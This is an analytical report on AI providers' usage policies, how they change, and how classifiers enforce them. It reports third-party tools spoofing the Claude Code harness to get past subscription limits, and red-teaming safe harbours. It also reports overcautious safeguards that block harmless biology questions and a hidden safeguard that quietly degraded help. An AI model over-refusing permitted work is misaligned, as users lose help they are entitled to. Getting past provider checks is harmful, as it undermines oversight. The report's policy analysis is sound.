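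OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing" without saying who has to solicit the test. A public offer of rewards for reporting flaws should count as solicitation. But a hospital might want to know how often the model gives dangerous advice before letting doctors use it, and that would be a safety test OpenAI didn't ask for. Elsewhere in the policy, OpenAI allows "model evaluation and benchmarking" within certain boundaries, but that sentence appears among the rules on training rival models, so it may only mean that evaluation doesn't break those rules. OpenAI is unlikely to want hospitals to skip such tests, so the ban will probably depend on which tests the company chooses to object to.

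In the last case, a battery manufacturer that opposes a new tariff wants a letter to legislators and a set of messages that its employees can send under their own names. Anthropic once prohibited lobbying and campaign content outright. It narrowed the ban in September 2025 to deceptive, disruptive and targeted uses, and in November 2026 it also dropped its blanket rule against personalised campaign targeting, as Rijo reports. The letter is therefore acceptable if it is honest and signed by the company. A legislator's staff might call it misleading to cite the jobs that the tariff would destroy and omit those it would create, although advocates have always selected facts in this way.

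The employees' messages are harder to judge. Anthropic prohibits astroturfing, which means faking grassroots support, and concealing who sponsors a message. These employees are real people who may well oppose the tariff. But the company wrote their words, and if it asks Claude for 500 versions so that the messages look spontaneous, it misleads legislators about where they came from. A line at the bottom of each message saying that the company helped write it would solve much of the problem.

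It is unclear whether OpenAI allows people to use its services even for an honest lobbying letter. The company prohibits using them "to manipulate or deceive people", among other things, "including any use for" a list of activities. One of them is "political campaigning, lobbying", followed by election interference. A strict reader would take "any use" to mean that all lobbying is prohibited. A lenient reader would treat the list as examples of manipulation and deception, which would allow honest lobbying. The strict reading fits the words better, but it would also mean that a charity can't use ChatGPT to write to a minister, and many charities probably do.

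### What surveys of the policies have found

For a survey of providers' prohibitions, Klyman read 30 policies line by line, as they stood in April 2024, and recorded which of 127 prohibited uses each one mentioned. Anthropic mentioned 69, the most of any developer, while OpenAI mentioned 46 and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi mentioned six. Misinformation or disinformation appeared in 26 policies, as did harassment or abuse. Political content appeared in only nine and weapons in seven.

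The numbers are a poor measure of how much each developer prohibited, because Klyman counted a use only when the wording was nearly identical to his category, and all 30 policies also had a catch-all ban on illegal content. Six broad bans can cover as much as 69 narrow ones. The catch-all also weakens his suggestion that some developers may respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability. He based this on more policies mentioning misinformation than child sexual abuse material, but a ban on illegal content already covers child sexual abuse material, so developers have less need to list it separately than misinformation, most of which is legal.

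His examples show how much broad wording can cover. Meta prohibited using its Llama 2 model for activities that risk death or bodily harm, including the operation of "heavy machinery", a term it did not define. A robotics company that used Llama 2 to turn spoken instructions into robot commands could plausibly have been in breach. The developers also disagreed about common terms. Some banned misinformation entirely, while the Technology Innovation Institute banned only verifiable disinformation intended to cause harm, so a customer who learned the rule from one provider could easily break another's.

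*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third edition of a scorecard on what AI companies disclose. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, five of them about acceptable use policies. The companies averaged 69% on those five, compared with about 41% on the whole index. Anthropic met all five, OpenAI met three and Meta met two.

Every company disclosed who may use its model and which uses it permits and prohibits. They lost points only for not explaining how they enforce the policy, how often they do so, or how the rules vary by region. Meta disclosed none of these three, and OpenAI only one. These omissions are a serious problem for anyone interpreting a vague ban, because past enforcement would show what the provider takes it to mean.

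A high score on the index doesn't show that a policy is clear. A company gets credit for publishing its list of prohibited uses, and a list full of phrases like "misleading information" can earn the same point as one with exact definitions. Wan and colleagues also dropped the earlier indicators on whether companies justify their enforcement decisions and allow appeals. In the 2024 figures that Klyman cites, seven of 14 developers said whether they gave a justification and eight said whether users could appeal. Both surveys predate the policies of November 2026.

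### The case for leaving rules vague

*Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the Harvard law professor and economist Louis Kaplow, is the classic analysis of when vagueness is worth having. A rule, in Kaplow's sense, settles what is permitted before people act, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. A standard, such as a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves that to be settled afterwards. Rules take more work to write because someone has to think through the cases in advance. Standards take more work to use because everyone affected has to predict how an official will apply them, and the official has to work out what they require in each case.

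The better choice therefore depends on how often the issue comes up. Suppose that defining hiring decisions precisely costs a provider an extra $300,000 in staff time and legal work, and saves each employer $500 in legal advice. The savings match the cost once 600 employers have relied on the rule. If a ban concerns a laboratory technique that only three customers could attempt, the same spending would be wasteful, and a general ban on dangerous work makes more sense.

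Providers have two further arguments against precise rules. A precise rule, like a published detection method, helps people get around it. If a policy defined a fake network as ten or more websites, a propagandist could avoid the rule by building nine. Also, a precise list can't include a misuse that nobody has thought of yet. Anthropic wrote its new examples after seeing influence operations, weapons development and surveillance during the previous year. A provider that revises its policy about once a year needs some way to stop dangerous new uses between revisions.

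Kaplow's analysis supports vague rules less than a provider might hope, because many of the disputed uses are common. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) drew on 250,000 conversations from a single week and found that 5.75% of US conversations on its consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues. By Kaplow's reasoning, political writing is common enough to justify the effort of writing a precise rule in advance instead of judging each case afterwards.

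His analysis also depends on who learns from each decision. When a court decides what speed is reasonable, it publishes its reasons and later drivers can rely on them, so the standard gradually becomes something like a rule. A provider that suspends an account tells only that customer, if anyone. The next customer has to guess what the same vague words mean, or learn by trial and error what the provider's classifiers allow.

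Vague rules also deter people from doing things that are allowed. Anthropic admitted this about its old ban on lobbying and campaign content, which users said had limited policy research, civic education and political writing. The company's figures suggest that nearly everyone a loose political rule could affect is doing something legitimate. About 0.51% of US conversations concerned elections or voting, and requests that broke its election rules made up about 0.002%, or roughly one violation for every 250 election conversations. The ratio is rough because 0.002% of a sample of 250,000 would be only about five violations, and it also depends on how Anthropic interprets its rules.

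Vague prohibitions hurt cautious customers most. The phrase "misleading information" might put off a hospital's lawyers but not a determined scammer. Klyman gives the example of harm-reduction services for people who use drugs, which could fall under bans on content about illicit substances. He also points out that lawyers may steer their companies to models without use restrictions. A provider that lost careful customers this way would be left with the careless ones.

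The other danger is selective enforcement. If a rule arguably covers thousands of customers, the provider can choose which of them to punish, and the choice may reflect bad publicity or commercial rivalry. Most of the evidence for this comes from social media. Klyman recounts that critics regularly accused social media companies of tolerating far-right content while enforcing their rules against Muslims, people of color and dissidents. Nobody has shown the same pattern among AI providers, but they publish so little about enforcement that it would be hard to detect.

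The case for vague prohibitions is strongest for rare and dangerous uses, where a provider may need to act before it can write a good rule. That reason carries little weight for lobbying letters and newspaper profiles, which people were writing long before chatbots existed.

### Why a court can strike down a vague statute but not a vague policy

American courts can refuse to enforce a statute that is too vague. This doctrine, called void for vagueness, comes from the Constitution, which bars the government from taking away life, liberty or property without due process of law. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court considered an Oklahoma law that required contractors to pay at least "the current rate" of wages in the locality or face a fine or prison. Wages varied, and the law didn't define which rate counted or how far the locality extended. The Court held that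 a law is void if people "of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning".

The doctrine aims to let people learn what is prohibited before they act, and to keep officials from deciding case by case whom to punish. The second aim was decisive in *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), where the Court struck down a California law requiring people who wandered the streets to show police "credible and reliable" identification. In practice, the law let an officer decide on the spot whether someone had complied.

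OpenAI's "could cause risk or harm" resembles a clause that the Court struck down in *Johnson v. United States* (2015), which lengthened prison sentences for people previously convicted of crimes that posed "a serious potential risk of physical injury". But under that clause, judges had to imagine the ordinary version of a crime and estimate its risk, without looking at what the defendant had actually done. The Court did not cast doubt on laws that apply a standard of risk to real conduct, as OpenAI's clause does. Courts also tolerate more vagueness when the penalty is civil than when it is criminal, but less when a law restricts speech. So even if the vagueness doctrine applied to usage policies, some of the loose clauses would probably survive.

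The vagueness doctrine does not apply when a private provider enforces its own policy, because the Constitution's due process clauses restrain governments. A federal appeals court applied the same principle to free speech in *Prager University v. Google* (2020). It held that hosting a huge forum open to the public does not make YouTube a state actor, so the First Amendment did not limit how it treated videos. A customer could use the vagueness doctrine against a government that ordered a cut-off under an unclear statute, but could rely only on contract and consumer law against the provider.

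The reason for the difference is that a person can't opt out of a criminal statute, while a customer can choose another provider, and losing an account is much less serious than going to prison. But the doctrine's two aims make just as much sense for a usage policy. The supermarket chain needs to know the rule before it builds its scheduling system, and it has just as much reason to worry if a provider employee can decide afterwards what the rule was.

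### A safe harbour for people who test models

Independent researchers have made the most concrete proposal for handling an overbroad ban. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues asked companies for two commitments. A legal safe harbour would be a promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and report flaws responsibly. A technical safe harbour would protect those researchers from losing their accounts. Since a company can't easily tell a researcher from an attacker, they suggested letting universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers in advance, or giving suspended researchers a proper appeal.

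The second promise matters more in practice, because few companies sue academics but a suspension halfway through a study can ruin it. Klyman reports that none of the seven major developers examined gave researchers a comprehensive exemption from its usage policy. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking companies not to enforce their policies disproportionately against this kind of work.

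Some companies responded to the proposal. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its legal protection to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. Companies still differed in late 2025. Wan and colleagues used seven indicators on monitoring after release, one of which was whether a company discloses its policy on legal action against good-faith evaluators. Only IBM met all seven. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI met none, so they had disclosed no such policy. The indicator measures only disclosure, so a company could in theory meet it by disclosing a policy of suing all good-faith evaluators.

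Five of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Google, disclosed how outside researchers can get free credits to use their models. The credits pay for testing but do not by themselves give researchers permission to jailbreak the models.

The current usage policies fall well short of a technical safe harbour. Anthropic has verification programmes and can authorise jailbreaking in advance, so researchers have something definite to ask for. OpenAI could approve a tester through its case-by-case exceptions, but its ban on "unsolicited safety testing" contains no exemption for good faith or academic work. With either company, a researcher who suspects that a model is unsafe may need permission from the company that the findings would embarrass. Longpre and colleagues suggested bringing in outside reviewers largely to avoid that.

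## Establishing which version of the terms applied

A lobbying firm that had Claude draft a letter to a senator on 1 September 2025 would have broken Anthropic's rules, but the same request would have been allowed two weeks later. Anthropic's June 2024 policy prohibited "political lobbying to actively influence the decisions of government officials". On 15 August 2025 Anthropic announced a narrower rule, which took effect on 15 September. If Anthropic had suspended the firm in October over the letter, the firm's case would have depended on which version applied.

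To establish which version applied, someone has to find out when the customer did what it is accused of and which text of each document was in force that day. Under Anthropic's current business terms, changes "will not apply retroactively", which protects customers from stricter rules written after the event. This wouldn't help the lobbying firm, because the looser rule doesn't apply retroactively either.

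### Who may change what, and how quickly

A customer that accepts a provider's standard terms usually agrees to let the provider change them later, which lawyers call unilateral amendment. Anthropic can amend its business terms by posting a new version on its website, which binds every customer after 30 days without a signature or a click. Changes that respond to a change in law take effect immediately. Amendments made any other way need both sides' signatures.

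The 30 days can start when Anthropic posts a change on its website, so a customer that never checks the site may learn of the change only after it takes effect. Anthropic offers to email customers when it updates these terms or the usage policy, but the business terms don't require that email for a change to take effect.

Individuals get more or less protection depending on the provider and where they live. The OpenAI row below covers users outside Europe.

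| Contract | When a change binds | What counts as acceptance | Leaving over a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, business | 30 days after posting or notice; at once for changes in law | Nothing further | Customer may terminate at any time |
| Anthropic, US consumer | On posting or notice | Continued use | No refund on cancelling |
| Anthropic, European consumer | At least 30 days after notification; sooner for law or security | Not leaving before the change | Refund for the unused period |
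| OpenAI, consumer | 30 days after notice if the change is materially adverse; otherwise on posting | Continued use | No refund unless the law requires one |

Anthropic gives its European consumers the best deal of the four. It must notify them of changes likely to affect their use or their rights, and it refunds those who bought a subscription on its website and leave before the change takes effect. American subscribers who object can only stop using a service they have already paid for.

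OpenAI initially decides which changes are materially adverse. If it decides a change is not, it can post the new text and apply it the same day. Users can refuse an update and keep their accounts only when it changes the arbitration terms. If they opt out within 30 days after the update takes effect, they remain bound by the last arbitration terms they agreed to.

A usage policy is a separate document, so a provider can change what customers may do without amending the main contract. OpenAI's consumer terms date from 1 January 2026. On 13 November that year, it updated its service terms, which override the main agreement in a conflict, and on 20 November it changed its list of prohibited uses. A ChatGPT user suspended at the end of that month would have needed to check all three documents.

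OpenAI promises 30 days' notice of changes to "these Terms", which expressly include the service terms but only require users to comply with the usage policies. Read strictly, the promise therefore doesn't cover changes to the usage policies. OpenAI still gave 30 days in 2026. It posted the new policy on 21 October and confirmed in *We're updating our Usage Policies* (2026) that the old version would remain in effect until 20 November. Anthropic's terms for business customers do define the usage policy as part of the contract, so the 30 days should apply to it too.

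### Fourteen entries in OpenAI's changelog

At the end of its usage policy, OpenAI lists 14 updates between February 2021 and October 2026. Nine date from the first two years. Sorted by OpenAI's own descriptions, they come out like this:

- **Tighter: 3.** OpenAI added case-by-case requirements in March 2021, content guidelines in November 2021, and new approval requirements in October 2026.
- **Looser: 2.** In October and November 2022 it removed the barriers developers faced before launch.
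- **Editorial or unclear: 9.** These include a clarification about tweet generators, two reorganisations in 2022, and the move to one set of policies for all products in October 2025.

The sorting is rough. In November 2021, for example, OpenAI also edited its lists of approved and disallowed uses, and the changelog doesn't show whether those edits tightened or loosened the rules. A bigger problem is that OpenAI's descriptions can make a real change to the rules sound like a change in wording.

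The clearest case is the entry for 10 January 2024, which describes the new policy as clearer and more specific to each service. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) compared the texts. The old policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, with examples including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The new one prohibited users from harming themselves or others and gave developing or using weapons as an example, but it omitted the words "military and warfare". The Decoder (2024) published screenshots of both versions that show the same deletion.

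OpenAI's spokesperson, Niko Felix, first said the company wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply. He declined to say whether the ban on harm covered all military use. In a later email he said OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that the update was meant to allow "these discussions". This suggests the change was not purely editorial. The old ban, as written, barred an army from using ChatGPT to process procurement orders, but the new policy probably allowed it, provided the orders had nothing to do with weapons.

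It is less certain how much the old ban restrained anyone. The Intercept had asked OpenAI the year before whether it would enforce the ban, and the company wouldn't say.

OpenAI also described part of its October 2026 update as clarifying the requirements for high-stakes uses. The October 2025 version prohibited automating "high-stakes decisions" in sensitive areas without human review. The new version prohibits automating high-stakes "actions", including transactions and submissions. An AI agent that files a visa application for someone who has already decided to apply makes a submission but not the decision, so the old wording arguably didn't cover it. The agent's developer may now have a new duty to add human review, but wouldn't learn this from OpenAI's description of the change as a clarification.

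The changelog is therefore useful for dates but unreliable for content. Anyone who may have to defend a particular use should save the full policy on the day the use begins and again whenever the date at the top changes.

### Anthropic's rules from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has changed its grounds for acting against users as well as the uses it prohibits. Under its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), the company might issue a warning or adjust the customer's safety settings if it discovered a violation. The June 2024 version applied if Anthropic "learned" of a violation, and it listed throttling, suspension and termination but not warnings. The November 2026 version restored warnings but required only that Anthropic suspect a violation. So a customer suspended without a warning in 2025 had a weaker argument from the policy than one suspended in 2023, though none of these versions required a warning.

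Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) announced changes that tightened some rules and loosened others. Anthropic explicitly banned inferring people's race or religion from biometric data, and required extra safeguards for uses such as legal guidance and healthcare decisions. It also let organisations build Claude into products for children if they added safety features, and allowed police in more countries to use Claude for tasks such as summarising documents. Customers had 27 days to adapt, compared with the 30 that Anthropic's business terms now promise.

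Anthropic gave 31 days' notice of its 2025 policy, which loosened its rules on politics and added a section on hacking and other attacks on computer systems. The 2026 policy also loosened some rules and tightened others. Some of its changes are easy to miss because they are deletions. For example, in 2024 Anthropic required a professional to review news articles that customers generated and published automatically, but its current list of high-risk areas doesn't include journalism.

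The September 2025 ownership rule affected customers who had not changed how they used Claude. Under the current business terms, a rule like that would take 30 days to bind existing customers, unless Anthropic could show that it was responding to a change in law. Anthropic's stated concern about subsidiaries getting around the old restrictions would not qualify for that exception.

### The ban on outside tools

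In early 2026 Anthropic and Google both acted against people who had connected other companies' software to their subscriptions. The users' complaint that the rules had changed while they were subscribed is only partly true, at least for Anthropic.

The dispute was about harnesses, programs that run a model through a long series of steps. According to VentureBeat, OpenCode, an open-source coding tool, logged in with a person's Claude subscription and identified itself to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. This was attractive because the most expensive subscription cost a flat $200 a month, while the API charged by usage. One user estimated that a month of heavy coding could cost more than $1,000 through the API.

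In January, Anthropic blocked these tools. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said the company had "tightened our safeguards against spoofing the Claude Code harness". He said the tools caused bugs and patterns of use that Anthropic couldn't diagnose. The new filters also automatically banned some accounts by mistake. Anthropic lifted all the known bans, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Shihipar said the company planned to clarify the policy on the login screen.

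In February, Anthropic clarified in its Claude Code documentation that using a subscription's login tokens "in any other product, tool, or service" would violate its terms. After an outcry, the company said that nothing was changing, as Engineer's Codex's *Anthropic's Confusing Claude Subscription Policy, Explained* recounts. The consumer terms kept their date of 8 October 2025, although The AI Report's *Anthropic Clarifies Terms for Third-Party AI Agents, Impacting OpenClaw Users* (2026) describes the clarification as an update to them, effective 18 February. Anthropic had instead changed its documentation, which can still bind users because the consumer terms require them to follow any guidelines that the company posts.

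Even then, subscribers could still run OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that carries out tasks for its users. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reported that Anthropic announced late on Friday 3 April that this would end. The change took effect on Sunday. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026) reported that subscribers could buy extra usage or pay through the API, and received a one-time credit worth a month's subscription.

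By mid-May, Anthropic had reversed part of the ban. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reported that Anthropic let paid subscribers use outside tools again but charged that use against a separate monthly credit. In November, Anthropic added a usage policy rule that explicitly bans giving people unauthorised access to Claude, for example by sending their requests through a personal subscription or disguising which program the requests come from.

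By January, Anthropic's consumer terms had prohibited access "through automated or non-human means" for at least three months, except with an API key or explicit permission. They also prohibited bypassing Anthropic's protective measures. An agent that writes and tests code all night is automated in any ordinary sense, and a tool that falsely identifies itself as Claude Code is bypassing a restriction, so the developers of these tools had fair warning.

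An ordinary subscriber had much less to go on. Someone who typed each request into OpenCode could reasonably think a person was using Claude, not a bot. The subscription Anthropic sold also included Claude Code, which itself automates long tasks, and the login had worked for months. Under the contract, Anthropic didn't waive the rule by not enforcing it, but people learn what a vague rule means largely from how the provider applies it. The plan to add an explanation to the login screen suggests Anthropic knew the old wording wasn't enough.

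It also matters whether Anthropic blocked the tool or banned the person. Its American consumer terms let it change the service at any time without notice, so it could make OpenCode stop working even if no one had broken a rule. To close someone's account for a violation and keep the money, it has to believe that the person broke the terms.

Google had a blunter rule. Section 6 of the terms for Antigravity, its AI coding tool, bans "using the Service in connection with products not provided by us". In February people began reporting that Google had suspended their access to Antigravity after they connected OpenCode or OpenClaw. One forum post, *Important Reminder*, cited section 6 as the reason. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Antigravity account disabled*, a paying customer complained of bans without warning or a clear way to appeal, and said similar connections to OpenAI, Claude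 and GitHub had caused no trouble.

That wording clearly covers OpenClaw. Taken literally, it also covers programmers who use Antigravity on a Mac or save the code to GitHub, and Google presumably doesn't mean to suspend them. A suspended user who wanted to argue that the rule was new would need a dated copy of the terms from before the suspension. If those terms already contained the wording, the better complaint is that almost everyone was breaking the rule and Google chose whom to punish.

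### The law on one-sided changes

American courts are wary of a contract that one side can rewrite at will. They call a promise illusory when the person making it remains free not to perform, as in "I will sell you my car unless I change my mind." A provider that could change any of its duties at any time, even for past events, would have promised very little.

In *Harris v. Blockbuster* (2009), a federal court in Texas applied this reasoning to a video rental company. Blockbuster's online terms required customers to arbitrate disputes, but also let the company change the terms at any time, with changes taking effect as soon as they were posted. Nothing stopped it from applying a change to a dispute that had already begun. The court held that the arbitration clause was illusory and refused to enforce it.

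*Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007) was about whether a customer had notice of new contract terms. Talk America took over Joe Douglas's long-distance telephone contract and posted new terms on its website, adding charges, an arbitration clause and a ban on class actions. Douglas kept using the service for four years and said he had never seen the new terms. A federal appeals court held that he wasn't bound by changes he didn't know about, and that customers have no duty to keep checking a website for changes to their contract.

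Both Anthropic and OpenAI choose California law for their American customers. California courts often imply a duty to use a power to amend in good faith, which can save the contract from being illusory, but they still limit what the power covers. In *Badie v. Bank of America* (1998), a state appeals court refused to let a bank add an arbitration clause under its general right to change credit card terms. The original contract had not dealt with arbitration.

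Anthropic's business terms avoid the worst of Blockbuster's problems because they include a waiting period and rule out retroactive changes. A customer could still use *Douglas* to argue that posting new terms isn't real notice. Anthropic would reply that the customer agreed to that method when it signed up, and Anthropic would have a decent chance of winning. Its American consumer terms are easier to challenge because they have no waiting period and treat continued use as consent even if the user never saw the new text.

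Winning this argument may not help a suspended customer much. It usually means that the old rule applies, so the customer hasn't broken the contract. But Anthropic can end a business contract for convenience on 30 days' notice, and a court that rejects an amendment doesn't oblige the company to keep serving the customer after that.

The EU gives consumers stronger protection. Under its 1993 directive on unfair contract terms, an unfair term in a standard contract doesn't bind the consumer. The directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes a power to change the contract without a valid reason stated in it. But a company may reserve the right to change an open-ended contract if it gives reasonable notice and the consumer is free to leave. Anthropic's European terms follow this pattern closely, although they introduce the reasons for a change with "for example", which allows for unstated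 reasons. Business customers can't rely on the directive.

A separate EU directive from 2019 covers changes to a digital service itself. If a change harms the consumer's use in more than a minor way, the company must explain it a reasonable time in advance, and the consumer can normally cancel free of charge within 30 days. A subscriber in Berlin who had bought Claude mainly to run OpenClaw could argue that two days' notice over a weekend in April was not reasonable. Anthropic's best answer would be that the service it sold never included use with OpenClaw, because its terms had always prohibited automated access.

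## How providers detect violations and how often they err

A customer may know which rules applied but not why the provider thinks it broke them. Providers usually first identify suspected violations with software. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, last updated in May 2026, lists classifiers, reasoning models, hash-matching and blocklists among the company's automated tools. OpenAI also acts on reports from users, and its staff "may review flagged content".

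Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images, so it rarely makes mistakes but can't recognise anything new. A classifier can detect new material, but it can also flag innocent material or miss violations. Anthropic uses both to find child abuse images. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, hash-matching produced 12,614 of the 15,079 reports the company sent to the US clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026, and a classifier produced 2,018. No list of fingerprints exists for most other violations, so providers depend on classifiers to find them.

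### From a prompt to a suspension

When a pharmacist asks one of Anthropic's Fable models how much of a common painkiller would be fatal, classifiers automatically check the request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory, so text in a supplier's PDF could get her request blocked. When a classifier flags a request, the app usually passes it to a less capable Claude model and tells the user. A developer who connects through the API gets a refusal unless they have set up a fallback.

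Running a good classifier on every request takes a lot of computing power, so Anthropic's researchers have tried using two. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a classifier that needs less computing power screens every exchange and a more accurate one checks only those the first flags. In one version, the first classifier flagged about 10% of traffic. A false flag doesn't affect the user as long as the second classifier corrects it, so the researchers could let the first flag exchanges more readily.

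In its policy, Anthropic warns users not to read a block as an accusation. This is sensible because harmless users can be blocked even when errors are rare. If each request had an independent 0.05% chance of being blocked, a person who sent 1,000 harmless requests a year would have a 39% chance of at least one block. A pharmacist's chance would be higher because many of her ordinary questions are about poisons.

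The next stage is to review accounts over time. Anthropic keeps the prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days, with exceptions for some business customers. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that espionage and extortion campaigns may become visible only when classifiers can analyze many requests together. Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on "thresholds of violative behavior" across the entire account, but it doesn't say whether a threshold is a number of flags or a share of traffic. If it is a number, a firm with 50,000 end users could exceed it simply because of its size.

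Providers also have to work out which accounts the same people control. Anthropic prohibits spreading misuse over several accounts and returning under a new one after a ban, and it can't enforce either rule by looking at accounts one at a time. It doesn't publish the signals it uses to link accounts. Payment cards, devices and office networks are obvious candidates, but innocent colleagues often share all three. Anthropic can also put an entire organisation on hold for "unusual activity", even when a member's own account is in good standing.

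A person may then look at the flag. Anthropic's staff can't, by default, read the conversations it retains from its most capable models, but a small group of approved reviewers can open them through a logged process, for example after an automated flag. OpenAI says only that its staff "may" review, and since it lists reasoning models among its detection tools, another model might do the second review. Neither company promises that a person will check the evidence before an account is suspended. OpenAI considers legal requirements, the severity of the violation and any earlier violations when it chooses a sanction.

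Some large customers will be able to review flags of possible misuse themselves. Anthropic acknowledged in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that a person adds value by "confirming real misuse and clearing false positives". Many banks and other regulated firms wanted their own employees to do this, because outsiders may not be allowed to see the data. Under the new system, announced in September 2026, Anthropic's software still looks for misuse but sends the flags to the customer. This should help honest firms, since a drug company's security team knows what its toxicologists work on. It does little for small businesses or individual subscribers, who have no security team.

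### How a threshold turns a vague rule into a working one

A classifier typically gives each exchange a score that roughly estimates how likely it is to be harmful. The provider chooses the score at which the software acts. A threshold of 0.5 will block many pharmacists with legitimate questions, and raising it to 0.95 will block fewer of them but let through more poisoners. The threshold largely determines what a customer can do, but it isn't in the usage policy.

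Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company trains its classifier. The company first writes a "constitution", a set of rules that separate allowed from blocked content. It then uses those rules to turn a phrase like "dangerous materials" into thousands of sorted examples, and trains the classifier on them.

In several of their tests, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that a classifier would flag 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They chose how many refusals they could tolerate, and that number determined which requests were blocked. This is a reasonable way to run a filter, but readers can't tell from the policy alone which requests it will block.

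Anthropic also blocks some requests that it expects to be harmless. The company calls this a "safety margin" in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and says it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At launch in June 2026, the company blocked almost all biology requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade to a weaker model. By the time the article came out, Fable 5 answered the question normally.

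In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology constitution and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 became much more likely to help people interpret their lab results. Anthropic gave only an outline of the old and new limits in blog posts. The usage policy did not change, so a customer who read only the policy would have missed the difference.

Publishing the working rule in full would help people avoid detection, and nobody could write it down completely anyway. The constitution guides the classifier's training, but the rule the classifier applies is in its weights, and Anthropic learns what that rule is partly by testing the classifier.

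Anthropic also hid one of Fable 5's safeguards at first. When a request concerned advanced AI development, the system limited the quality of its help without telling the user. The only notice was in a 319-page safety document (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). According to Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic reasoned that people can probe a visible safeguard, so a hidden one can be narrower and have fewer false positives. That may be true, but users couldn't report the safeguard's mistakes if they didn't know it had been applied, which would have made false positives harder for Anthropic to find. The company apologised within days and made the safeguard visible.

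### What the published error rates measure

Anthropic has published more figures than most providers, but the figures use different units and cover different safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) and the paper by Cunningham and colleagues tested classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives a figure for the launch version of Fable 5, whose classifiers covered cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate for the safeguard on AI development. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects outside testers' results.

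| Safeguard | Published rate | Measured on |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons classifiers, 2025 | 0.38% more refusals | 5,000 random conversations from Claude's free and Pro users |
| Weapons classifiers, January 2026 | 0.05% flagged | Live traffic, with the classifier watching but not blocking |
| Fable 5 at launch, June 2026 | Under 5% of sessions | Anthropic's early data |
| Fable 5, AI development only | About 0.03% of traffic | Anthropic's estimate |
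| Fable 5, outside test | About 8% of tasks | Artificial Analysis' index of ten capability tests |
| Fable 5, outside test | About 35% of tasks | Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for AI agents |

The first result, a 0.38% increase across 5,000 conversations, is only 19 extra refusals. Allowing only for chance, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 0.6%. The test also left out business customers, who might ask more technical questions than people on a free plan.

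The outside tests came out so much higher partly because they include many science questions. Vals AI, another testing firm, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all of the firm's biology and cybersecurity questions. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when a weaker Claude model answered the questions it refused, and 55.56% when the testers counted refusals as failures. So the safeguards must have blocked at least 37% of the questions, though these were exam questions asked only to test the model.

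An average can also hide how badly a safeguard affects a few customers. Anthropic expected its safeguard on AI development to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations accounted for all the affected traffic and sent an average number of requests, the safeguard would have affected roughly 30% of their requests.

Later figures show improvement but are hard to compare with the earlier ones. In August, Anthropic reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its tests. *Made with Fable 5.1* then gave the same figure for a narrower group, harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. The newer model also had about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code. Part of this drop came from a rule change. Anthropic now let the model look for software vulnerabilities, so the classifier made fewer mistakes partly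 because it no longer had to block those requests.

The errors do not always decrease. The classifier that Anthropic added before Fable 5 returned in July flags harmless coding requests more often than its predecessor. A spokesperson warned Fortune (2026) that false positives could increase while the company adapted its classifiers to new threats. Anthropic has a commercial reason to keep trying to reduce false positives. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

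All of these figures concern blocked requests, and none measures how often a suspended user turns out to be innocent. OpenAI's description of its enforcement contains no error rates. Providers can measure error rates, though. Microsoft says it tracks the precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of violations caught) of the classifiers in its Bing search engine.

European rules may lead providers to disclose more. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, the standard reporting form includes the share of automated decisions and indicators of their accuracy. Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*. The European Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, which placed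 it under the stricter rules, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). Anthropic already reports under the act, but only on the parts of Claude.ai that the act covers.

### Why most flags can be wrong

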